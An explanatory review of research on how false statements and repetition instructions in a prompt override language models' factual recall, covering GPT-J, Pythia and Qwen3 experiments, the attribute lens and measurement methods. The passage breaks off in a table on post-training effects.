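# How false statements and requests to repeat them override a language model's factual recall

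## How a language model recalls a fact, and how researchers measure interference

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) come to encode some of the many facts in the text it learns from. A model that has learned the relevant fact continues "The capital city of England is" with "London". Other text in the prompt can interfere with this recall. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) gave a model called GPT-J prompts that named Oslo as England's capital. The model almost never produced the correct answer when the prompt contained falsehoods of this kind.

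In this example, London is the *stored answer*, the correct answer that the model gives when the prompt contains no falsehood. Oslo is the *planted answer*, the false one that the prompt states. An *override* happens when the model gives the planted answer to a question that it answers correctly without the falsehood. *Interference* is a broader term for any case in which the prompt weakens the stored answer, even if the model still gives that answer.

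### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state.

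Each layer does two things to a hidden state. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, each head weighting those positions in its own way. Its feed-forward block, which most papers call an MLP, then works on each position separately. Both results join the hidden state by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers usually call this running sum the *residual stream*, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes it as a workspace in which information accumulates. In the models discussed here, attention heads can't use information from later tokens. When a prompt states a falsehood and then starts the same sentence again, the second "England" comes after "Oslo", so attention can carry traces of Oslo into the hidden states of the second "England" as well as to the end of the prompt.

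At the last position the model turns the final hidden state into one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that everything sums to one. For any two tokens the total cancels:

p(London) / p(Oslo) = e^(logit of London − logit of Oslo)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding five to every logit would change nothing, while adding five to just one multiplies that token's odds by about 150. The table gives an example with invented logits and treats London and Oslo as the only candidates.

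| Prompt (invented numbers) | London's logit | Oslo's logit | Odds | Probability of London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No falsehood | 20 | 12 | about 3,000 to 1 for London | 99.97% |
| Falsehood adds 5 to Oslo | 20 | 17 | about 20 to 1 for London | 95% |
| Falsehood adds 10 to Oslo | 20 | 22 | about 7 to 1 for Oslo | 12% |

A lead of 8 logits corresponds to very high odds, but adding 10 logits to a rival's score reverses it. London, the stored answer, scores 20 in every row, so the falsehood in the last row raised a rival's score above London's without lowering London's. A prompt could also produce the same odds by lowering London's score, so researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from the probabilities alone.

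### Where the stored answer comes from

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (England, has-capital-city, London). The object is also called the "attribute". In 2022 and 2023, researchers developed the usual account of how a model gets from the subject and relation to the object.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 facts. In the first run, they recorded every hidden state. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one clean hidden state at a time, a method they named causal tracing. Restoring just the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the lost points. Restoring feed-forward outputs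 at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. They proposed from these results that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Geva and colleagues then tested at which layers information reaches the last position. They stopped that position from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which carry the relation, cut it by 35 to 45% at earlier layers. In their account, early feed-forward blocks enrich the subject's last token with many associated attributes, the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the one attribute that the relation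 calls for. In GPT-2 XL, the attention output ranked the model's answer first in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries, so this last step is less universal than summaries of it suggest.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) supports this ordering in four newer models. Agarwal copied the hidden state at the end of one prompt into the same position in another. Copying the state from "language of France" into "capital of France" made the model answer "French" from the middle layers on. Copying the state from "capital of Japan" into the same prompt made it answer "Tokyo" only from 10 to 16 layers later. Information about the country was present early at the country's own token, but it had not yet reached the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

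Working mainly on Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, traced the correct answer's final score, or logit, to the sum of many separate contributions. Some attention heads respond to the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it, whatever the question. For example, a head that raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan does so even when the prompt asks for Jordan's country. Other heads respond to the relation and raise many possible answers, so a question about any country's capital raises the scores of many cities. The right answer scores highest because both kinds of head raise it. When the question asks for England's capital, a wrong capital such as Oslo therefore already has some of the support that London has, and a false statement naming Oslo adds to it.

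This account is simplified in at least two ways. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B nearly always needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about 80% of facts the researchers found a second set that also worked. They found these second sets by intervening in the models, so it is unclear whether the models use them in ordinary operation.

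Model families may also differ. According to Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, models built on Alibaba's Qwen family depend more on early attention than on feed-forward blocks. Their evidence is somewhat mixed, because a restoration test pointed to attention but severing those same attention layers had little effect. They then used a third, stronger intervention to try to settle the question. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an early feed-forward site in all four models it traced, including Qwen, with early attention as a secondary contributor. It seems safer to say that enrichment is followed by readout than to say which component does the enriching.

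None of these steps changes the model's parameters. A false sentence in the prompt changes hidden states only during that run, so the model will answer "London" again once the sentence is removed.

### Base and post-trained models

GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia are *base models*, trained only to predict text. The assistants that people use are *post-trained*, which means that developers have trained a base model further to follow instructions, converse or reason. Most close studies of recall use base models, so how well their findings apply to assistants depends on how much of the recall process stays the same after post-training.

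Post-training seems to preserve how a model stores facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped which layers and positions could flip a model's verdict on a statement from false to true. The maps for the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Hidden states from the base model also worked when transplanted into the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training adds new representations.

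*Represented but misread* (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from hidden states, on one version of a model (base or post-trained) and applied them to the other. The probes transferred well at the positions of the text itself. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, they transferred worse with depth in every model and task, even though a probe trained on the same version could still find the information. Findings about where a base model stores a fact therefore have a fair chance of holding for an assistant, but findings about which of several competing answers it gives are less likely to hold, because the answers compete where post-training changes the model most.

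### Separating override from ignorance

A model that answers "Oslo" after reading a false statement that names Oslo may not have known the correct capital. Most studies therefore ask each question without the falsehood first and keep only the facts that the model gets right. This filter can exclude more than half of the facts. Of 9,696 factual examples that Hernandez and colleagues collected, GPT-J answered 4,652 correctly. It got about 800 of 947 right on the continents of landmarks, but only about 180 of 994 on the names of people's mothers.

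Studies differ in how strictly they test whether a model knows a fact. Geva and colleagues kept a query only if the right answer was the model's first choice. Chughtai and colleagues accepted a right answer anywhere in the top ten, although in most of their cases it ranked first. The looser rule suits a study of mechanism but would not suit a count of overrides. If the right answer is London and the model ranked it fourth to begin with, there was no correct first choice for a false statement to override.

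Another way is to keep every fact and report baseline recall beside the result. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and also asked for the same facts without the false statement. When asked who wrote a book, the smaller models hardly ever gave the true answer after a false statement. This doesn't show that they were extremely suggestible, because GPT-2 and all Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% on those questions even without the false statement. In the baseline for capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the facts, so false statements on those topics did have correct answers to override.

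The filter removes the facts that a model half knows, where a false statement might do the most harm in practice. It also leaves each model with a different list of facts, and a larger model's list will include obscure ones that a smaller model's does not. Override rates for different models are therefore measured partly on different questions.

A wrong answer that passes the filter counts as an override, but it is not necessarily a fault. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, while facts continue to change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model trained before the final needs that result supplied in the prompt. Models also adjust recall to context in more routine ways. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) traced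 how, for facts that change over time, a date in the prompt steers four models to the answer that was valid then. The same responsiveness to context lets false text override recall, including text that an attacker has inserted into the prompt. When the prompt asks for a repetition, it is debatable whether "Oslo" is an error.

### Measures

The simplest measure is top-answer accuracy, the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the model's most probable next token. *Recall at k* counts a success if the correct answer is among the k most probable tokens, so recall at 1 is top-answer accuracy. In the last row of the table above, London is the second most probable token, so it counts as a success for recall at 2 but not for recall at 1. A large gap between recall at 1 and recall at 2 is a sign that the stored answer is often the second most probable token.

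Recall at k can be high by chance when a relation has few possible answers. In the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, each athlete plays one of only five sports. A model that ranked those five sports at random would place the right one in its top three 60% of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't show what the model said instead, so many studies report the shares of stored and planted answers separately. These need not add up to 100%. Fouilhé and colleagues computed them in two ways. In one, they let the model write up to ten tokens and searched the output for the stored or planted city. In the other, they compared the probabilities of the two complete names and took the higher, which forces a choice. The methods agreed closely on the share of stored answers (a correlation of about 0.98) and less well on the share of planted ones (about 0.73), mainly because a model writing freely sometimes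 names a third city.

Many experiments check only the first token of the answer. This takes little compute and is usually harmless, but it can count a wrong answer as right when both answers begin with the same token. For example, Hernandez and colleagues list 69 universities whose names have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, because so many start with "University of".

All of these measures change only when the order of the answers changes. A *logit shift*, the change in a token's score between two conditions, can reveal smaller effects. In the middle row of the table, Oslo has gained 5 logits and its odds have risen about 150-fold, yet accuracy is unchanged. Because only the differences between logits are meaningful, researchers either track the difference between the stored and planted answers or first subtract the average over the whole vocabulary, which gives centred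 logits. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) raised a false answer by about 10 centred logits by forcing selected groups of internal features in the model Gemma-2-2B to new values, so a shift as large as the one in the invented example is at least possible from inside the network. Measuring a logit shift requires the model's raw scores. Researchers can get those in full from models whose weights they can download, but for most commercial assistants they have to count answers instead.

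## The GPT-J experiment: a falsehood stated twice, or stated with an order to repeat it

The experiment that introduced these two kinds of distraction takes up about half a page of a paper on a different subject. Hernandez and colleagues studied how a model gets from a subject such as England to an attribute such as London, and found that a simple formula approximates this computation for many relations. They used the formula to build the *attribute lens*, a method that reads a chosen attribute of a subject from the model's hidden states. To demonstrate the lens, they needed cases in which a model gives a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. They created these by putting false statements in the prompts they gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model from 2021.

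### The prompts

| Prompt type | Text that GPT-J continues |
|---|---|
| No falsehood | The capital city of England is |
| Repetition-distracted | The capital city of England is Oslo. The capital city of England is |
| Instruction-distracted | The capital city of England is Oslo. Repeat exactly: The capital city of England is |

A *repetition-distracted prompt* contains the falsehood twice, followed by the beginning of the same sentence. An *instruction-distracted prompt* contains the falsehood once, followed by "Repeat exactly" and the beginning of the sentence. Hernandez and colleagues describe the wording but don't print the full prompts, so the punctuation in the table is approximate.

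They used only facts that GPT-J would have completed correctly without the distraction, so its accuracy in that condition is 100% by construction. That figure may be too high. When they counted the facts that GPT-J could answer, they put eight correct examples of the same relation before each question, which makes a right answer more likely. They don't say whether the distracted prompts also began with such examples. If they didn't, GPT-J might have missed some of these facts on the bare sentence even without a falsehood, though this is unlikely to explain much of a fall to 2 or 3%.

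Hernandez and colleagues tested 11,891 prompts of each type but do not explain how they arrived at that number. Their dataset contains 11,089 facts in 47 relations, of which GPT-J answered about 5,474 correctly. Those correctly answered facts must therefore appear a little over twice each on average. The researchers may have paired each fact with several planted answers (Oslo in one prompt, Madrid in another) or pooled repeated trials.

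In either case, the 11,891 prompts are not independent tests, and the published totals can't be used to tell which relations are most common among them. If each relation's share of the prompts matches its share of the correct answers, then three relations (the continents of landmarks, the countries of landmarks and people's native languages) supply about 38% of the prompts. Capital cities, the relation in the standard example, would supply about 0.3%.

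### What happened to the correct answer

The table shows how often the correct answer was GPT-J's first choice (recall at 1) or among its top two or three.

| Condition | Recall at 1 | Recall at 2 | Recall at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No falsehood | 1.00 (by construction) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repetition-distracted | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Instruction-distracted | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Both distractions almost eliminated correct first choices. The few that remain may include accidents of scoring only the first token, such as cases where the stored and planted answers both begin with "University of".

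The two types of prompt differ much more in the lower ranks. The correct answer ranked exactly second (recall at 2 minus recall at 1) in 31% of repetition prompts and 14% of instruction prompts. It ranked third in another 8% of each type, which leaves it outside the top three in 59% of repetition prompts and 75% of instruction prompts. Rounding could change these percentages by a point, far too little to explain the gap between the two types.

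After two copies of the falsehood, the stored answer often ranked second. After "Repeat exactly", it usually ranked below the planted answer and at least two other tokens, assuming that the planted answer ranked first. Hernandez and colleagues don't report what those other tokens were. They could be other cities, or a quotation mark or a line break, which often come before a repeated sentence.

Some stored answers will have ranked second because there were few possible answers. About a quarter of the facts that GPT-J answered correctly belong to relations with six or fewer possible answers, mostly continents, sports and musical instruments. If a prompt says that a landmark in Kenya is in Europe, "Africa" has to outrank only three other continents in the dataset to come second. This affects both types of prompt, so it can't easily explain the difference between them, but 31% is probably too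 high an estimate of how often a stored answer would rank second among many candidates.

The repetition prompts contain two copies of the falsehood and the instruction prompts only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. It therefore doesn't establish that an instruction suppresses the truth more than repetition does, even if the results suggest it.

### How the attribute lens works

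The lens approximates the part of the network's computation that leads from the subject to the answer. Let *s* be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, taken after some chosen layer. Let *o* be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the model converts into a logit for each possible next token. Everything that the network does between those points amounts to a function F, which also depends on the surrounding text *c*:

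o = F(s, c)

F is complicated, but most smooth functions look nearly straight over a short distance. Starting from a known point s₀, one can therefore estimate F at a nearby point from its value and slope at s₀:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀)

If *s* and *o* were single numbers, W would be the slope. For example, the square of 3 is 9 and the slope of the squaring function there is 6, so the estimate for the square of 3.1 is 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, close to the true 9.61. The estimate for the square of 5 is 21, much further from the true 25. In GPT-J, *s* and *o* each consist of 4,096 numbers, so W is a grid of more than 16 million slopes, called a *Jacobian*. Each slope measures how much a small change in one number of *s* changes one number of *o*.

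Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that don't depend on *s* gives a simpler form:

F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

A formula based on one country might work badly for others, so Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b for eight examples of each relation and took the mean of each. For each example, they gave GPT-J a prompt that began with the other seven and their answers, to make the right kind of answer more likely. They call the resulting formula a *linear relational embedding*, a term from earlier work by Paccanaro and Hinton. It requires no training because the slopes come from the model itself.

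The averaged slopes turned out to be too shallow. When Hernandez and colleagues compared pairs of countries, the final hidden state changed about 4.2 times as much as W predicted for the capital-city relation. For athletes and their sports the ratio was about 2.5. They corrected for this by multiplying W by a constant, β, which they set to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why the constant matters. They scale the b term as well, and so can split the formula into the relation's average output, which they call the anchor, and a part that varies with the subject. Without scaling, the anchor dominates and the formula gives much the same answer for every subject.

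The correction improved *faithfulness*, the share of subjects for which the formula and the full model choose the same first token. Averaged over relations, faithfulness rose from 0.43 with β at 1 to 0.59 with β at 2.25. With β at 0, the formula does not use the subject, but faithfulness was still 0.17 because some relations have one very common answer.

The attribute lens applies this formula to any hidden state and passes the result through the model's own final step, which produces the token probabilities. An older method, the *logit lens*, applies the final step directly to a hidden state. That suits questions about the next token, which after "England" in these prompts is "is". The attribute lens uses the capital-city formula to produce a ranking of capitals instead. A different formula applied to the same hidden states gives a different attribute. For a prompt about Bill Bradley, a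 basketball player who became a US senator, one lens produced predictions about Bradley's sport and another about Bradley's university.

In the distraction experiment, Hernandez and colleagues applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, where the hidden state can already contain some information about Oslo.

| Where the answer comes from | Recall at 1 | Recall at 2 | Recall at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
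| GPT-J's output, repetition | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Attribute lens, repetition | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-J's output, instruction | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Attribute lens, instruction | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The lens ranked the correct answer first in more than half of the prompts, nearly all of which GPT-J got wrong. It did better on instruction prompts than on repetition prompts, although the correct answer ranked lower in GPT-J's output on the instruction prompts. The lower rank after "Repeat exactly" therefore doesn't seem to be caused by the correct answer being removed from the hidden state at the subject. The lens may have done worse on repetition prompts because they contain an additional copy of the falsehood, but no condition tests this.

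### Whether GPT-J "knows" the correct answer

Hernandez and colleagues present the lens as a way to find cases in which a model's output contradicts its internal knowledge. The best support for this comes from a separate test of whether the model uses the information that the lens reads. They ran the formula backwards to calculate how a subject's hidden state would have to change for the model to give a different answer, and then made that change. GPT-J normally continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", but after such an edit it continued with "guitar". The edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average across relations, and 99% of the time for capital cities. So the lens reads information that the model uses, at least in ordinary prompts. Hernandez and colleagues don't report the same test on distracted prompts, where GPT-J's answer came from something other than that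 information.

The lens's output at "England" may depend little on the rest of the prompt. In another test by Hernandez and colleagues, the formulas worked about as well on hidden states from prompts that contained only the subject, so the lens would probably return "London" for the word "England" alone. For capital cities, the layer that gave the best edits was the third of GPT-J's 28. If the distraction experiment used the same layer, the false statements had passed through very little of the network before the lens was applied.

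The scores also suggest that the false statements changed the subject's hidden state very little. On ordinary prompts, the lens's average faithfulness is about 0.49, weighting each relation by the number of facts GPT-J answered correctly. The lens scored 0.54 and 0.63 on the distracted prompts, so it did at least as well after a falsehood as it normally does. The comparison is rough, since the mix of relations among the 11,891 prompts is unknown. The scores would be easier to interpret if Hernandez and colleagues had also reported how often the lens returned the planted answer. When the lens misses London, it might be returning Oslo, which would mean the falsehood had reached the subject's hidden state, or it might just be inaccurate.

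The researcher also has to supply the lens's question by choosing the capital-city formula, which eight correct examples have already shaped. Rohweder and colleagues separated what the formula contributes from what the subject contributes. They tested a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model gave every capital and every largest city correctly, but the capital-city formula produced only 12 of the 22 capitals. They then combined the anchor from the capital-city formula with the subject-dependent part of the largest-city formula. This combination still produced 12 capitals, while the anchor alone produced none. In this test, the anchor supplied the relation, and the subject-dependent part supplied information about the country that worked about equally well for either question.

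This matters for the standard example because London is both England's capital and its largest city. A lens that returned the city most strongly associated with England would also produce "London".

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) found the same lack of specificity in GPT-J. They applied each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation and found that related formulas were often interchangeable. For example, a formula for the gender the model associates with an occupation did slightly better on personal characteristics than the formula made for them. They concluded that these formulas extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular relations.

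The lens also works well for only some relations. Its faithfulness in GPT-J exceeded 60% for almost half of them. It was 88% for capital cities, but only 21% for company headquarters, 7% for people's fathers and 6% for company chief executives. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, so a failure of the lens is not evidence that the model lacks the fact. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with hundreds of possible answers need a more complicated computation that a single linear step can't imitate.

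Rohweder and colleagues offer a different explanation: the lens works when the subject's name already makes the answer prominent. They measured how highly a model's answer ranks in a reading of the subject taken from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the name in place of the brackets. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B but only 0.43 in GPT-J, so the explanation is incomplete for GPT-J, the model used in the distraction experiment.

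Scoring only the first token makes both the lens and the output look more accurate than they are. GPT-J's lens for people's universities has a faithfulness of 0.64, but many university names share the first token "University". In Rohweder and colleagues' tests, OLMo-3-7B gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people, and a lens that matches that token has not identified which university. The problem is smaller for most other relations. In 33 of the 47, every possible answer has a different first token in GPT-J's vocabulary.

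*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) had already shown that correct answers could be recovered from a model misled by its prompt. In its experiment, a series of wrongly answered questions came before each new question. These wrong answers barely affected most models, but they lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. A method that looks for consistent truth values in the hidden states, without using any correct answers, scored 82.1% without the misleading questions and 83.8% with them. GPT-J's accuracy fell much further, probably because its prompts contained a false answer to the same question it was then asked.

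Recovering an answer from a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), a study of models that imitate wrong examples, notes that a trained classifier can find information that plays no part in the output, whereas the logit lens shows that an answer lies in a direction from which the model itself decodes tokens. The attribute lens falls somewhere between these methods. Its formula comes from the model's own derivatives, but the researchers measured them in prompts with correct examples, and the model processes the same hidden state differently in a distracted prompt.

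The lens results indicate only that, in more than half of the prompts, the hidden state at the last "England" would probably lead to "London" in an ordinary question about capitals. This suggests that the override mostly happens without erasing the stored answer at the subject. It doesn't show that GPT-J represents "Oslo" as false, or that it compares the two answers and rejects the true one. Later studies follow both answers to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its output.

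### What the design leaves out

The experiment combines two possible causes: how many times the falsehood appears and whether there is an instruction. A full comparison would need four conditions, but Hernandez and colleagues ran two. The table shows how often GPT-J's first choice was correct in each.

| | No instruction | "Repeat exactly" |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated once | not tested | 3% |
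| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | not tested |

The most important missing test is a single false statement with nothing added. The second copy and the instruction would have contributed almost nothing if one statement alone cut accuracy to 5%, but nearly all of the effect if it left accuracy at 80%. The published results are compatible with either case. Fouilhé and colleagues later tested a single false statement on 31 models, but GPT-J was not among them.

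Hernandez and colleagues also didn't test a neutral instruction. "Repeat exactly" both interrupts the text and adds a request for a copy, and replacing it with a phrase such as "Continue the text" would help to separate those effects. They didn't test a prompt that mentions Oslo without making a false claim, either. Such a prompt would show how much of the override depends on the statement about England and how much on the mere appearance of the word "Oslo".

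It is also unclear how many of GPT-J's answers count as mistakes. A base model's task is to predict how a text continues, and a text that has used the same sentence twice may well use it a third time. In the instruction prompts, answering "Oslo" follows the instruction. The drop in recall measures how completely the prompt controls the output, but it doesn't show whether the model accepted the falsehood or correctly predicted a repetition.

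Hernandez and colleagues computed their formulas for GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, but they report the distraction experiment only for GPT-J. GPT-J had no training in following instructions, so "Repeat exactly" could influence it only as a phrase that tends to come before a repetition. An assistant with such training might repeat "Oslo" even more reliably, or it might correct it to "London."

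## Completion tests with a single false statement

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested other base models on a falsehood stated once with nothing added, a condition the GPT-J experiment lacked. Each prompt put one false sentence about a capital city before an ordinary question: "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pythia-1.4B gave the false answer from the prompt in 26% of cases and the answer it had learned in training in 43%.

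This effect is much weaker than the near-total override in GPT-J, but the two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-J had to continue a sentence it had already seen, while Pythia had to answer a question. The Pythia figures also cover only capitals, including some the model might not have known.

The other 31% of Pythia-1.4B's answers named neither city. About three quarters of these repeated the name of the country. For example, the model wrote that Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda. Yu and colleagues don't report how often it made this mistake when the prompt had no false statement, so the false statement may not have caused it.

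### Common and rare countries

The 62,992 prompts paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others. Pythia's training data, a collection of 210 million documents called the Pile, is public, so Yu and colleagues could count how often each name appears in it. They sorted the names into ten equal groups, from rarest to most common.

Pythia-1.4B gave the stored answer more often for common countries than for rare ones. It gave the planted answer less often when the planted city was common, so it repeated Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models gave the stored answer more often overall. The increase appeared first among the most common countries and extended to rarer ones as models grew, up to Pythia-2.8B, the largest tested.

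Part of the trend could be ignorance, because a model that never learned the capital of an obscure territory can't give it. In the reproduction by Fouilhé and colleagues, Pythia-12B gave the stored answer for 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries, 38% for the fifth of the ten groups and 75% for the most common. Without a false statement, models of this size recalled at least 85% of capitals. Even if all the unknown capitals belonged to the rarest countries, they would fill at most one and a half of the ten groups, so ignorance can't explain the rise through the middle groups.

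Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a measure that doesn't depend on which answer comes first. Their *persuasion score* measures how far a statement *c* shifts the model's probabilities for all possible answers *a* to a question *q*:

persuasion = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln[ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all answers, and the score is zero if the statement changes nothing. In the invented example from the first section, adding 5 to Oslo's logit gives a score of about 0.19, and adding 10 gives about 6.7. The *susceptibility* of a country or person is the average score over many statements.

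One experiment compared 50 real and 50 invented names in each of 122 relations. When the question was open-ended, false statements swayed Pythia-6.9B significantly less about the real names in 73 of the relations. The model was also less swayed when a name and answer appeared near each other more often in the Pile, its training data, but the correlation was modest (−0.23). Familiarity therefore offers some protection, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will resist a false statement about a particular fact. Beginning the statement with "Definitely" made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions, where the word may simply favour "yes".

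### The reproduction on 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals test in 2026 on models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral 3). The models had between 0.12 and 32 billion parameters, and each received 47,299 prompts about capitals. Most results come from the models' freely written answers, but many follow-up tests compare the probabilities the models assign to the two cities' names.

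Models tend to favor the stored answer more often when the test compares probabilities than when they write freely. Pythia-2.8B gave the stored answer to 64% of prompts when it wrote freely, but assigned it a higher probability than the planted answer in 71% of a sample of 2,000 prompts.

Averaged over the 31 models, the share of stored answers was 0.30 for capitals. The researchers also tested athletes' sports, book authors, company founders, company headquarters and official languages. The share was only 0.07 for headquarters but 0.58 for official languages. A country's name often resembles the name of its language, as with "France" and "French", which may make the models more likely to give the stored answer.

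The five extra relations come from ParaConflict, a prompt set Li, Chen and Tong (2025) built for *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. Its short prompts state a falsehood and then begin the same sentence again. One, for example, says Amazon's headquarters are in Tokyo, then repeats the sentence up to the city's name. The capitals figure of 0.30 comes from prompts that ask a question instead, so the differences between capitals and the other relations probably reflect the form of the prompt as well as the subject.

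Li and colleagues had used the sentence format for all six relations, including capitals. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of correct answers among three base models (Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). The last column shows results for prompts in which a short passage elaborates on the false statement.

| Relation | No falsehood | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
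| Official languages | 96–97% | 20–47% | 0–1% |
| Capitals | 94–95% | 15–22% | 0–1% |
| Athletes' sports | 84–93% | 9–22% | 0–1% |
| Book authors | 56–81% | 2–47% | 0% |
| Company founders | 47–61% | 3–29% | 0% |
| Company headquarters | 64–80% | about 1% | 0–2% |

The GPT-J experiment did not include a condition with one false statement, no instruction, and the same sentence begun again. The middle column is the closest available substitute. In these three models, one false sentence removed most correct answers about capitals. GPT-J might not have behaved the same way, but this result makes it less likely that the second copy of the false statement or the words "Repeat exactly" caused most of the drop in its accuracy.

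The headquarters results also show that a low rate of stored answers does not always mean a model lacks the facts. All three models could name most of the headquarters without a false statement but almost none with one. Missing facts matter more for the smaller models in the reproduction, some of which could not name any book authors.

Fouilhé and colleagues therefore ran a second check, in which they removed the false statement and compared the probabilities of the true answer and a random wrong one. Every model gave the true answer the higher probability at least half the time in every relation. They take this as a sign that even the small models are biased towards the truth. But guessing would also give 50%, so the check is weak evidence that the models near that figure have stored any of the facts.

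### Model size

Larger models generally gave more stored answers, as Yu and colleagues had found, but the relationship was uneven. Fouilhé and colleagues measured it within each model family using Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' ranking by size with their ranking by number of stored answers. It is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The correlation averaged 0.85 over the six relations for the Qwen3 base models and 0.50 for Pythia. For company headquarters, Pythia's correlation was −0.56, so its larger models tended to do worse. The Ministral figures are less informative because each version comes in only three sizes. With three models, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 unless there are ties, and swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

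Pythia's results for capitals show that a trend may not hold beyond the models tested. The share of stored answers rose from 3% at 160 million parameters to 39% at 1.4 billion and 64% at 2.8 billion, the largest size Yu and colleagues had tested. It then fell to 34% at 6.9 billion and rose to only 44% at 12 billion, so size alone doesn't determine how often a model gives the stored answer.

The effect of a country's familiarity was also less general than the earlier work suggested. Since the training data for most of the models isn't public, Fouilhé and colleagues used a general word-frequency list instead of counts from the Pile. They counted a model as supporting the original finding if the correlation between frequency and stored answers was at least 0.3 and the share of stored answers was at least 5 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of countries than for the rarest tenth.

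Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions, and seven gave weaker support. Six showed no clear trend, and one, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

Some of the results may be flat because the rates were already too low to fall much further for rare countries. The post-trained Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer for about 1% of prompts in every country group. This can't be the whole explanation, since the base model of the same size gave it for 21 to 32% of prompts in every group and still showed no increase with familiarity.

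### Post-training

Several of the models came in both base and post-trained versions, so Fouilhé and colleagues could measure the effect of post-training. The table shows the change in the share of stored answers, in percentage points, averaged over the six relations. "Instruct" models are trained to follow instructions, and "reasoning" models are trained to work through a problem before answering.

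| Post-trained version | 3B or 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −4.6 | −23.3 | −16.0 |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | +13.0 | +27.6 | +22.2 |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | −4.9 | +0.3 | −10.4 |

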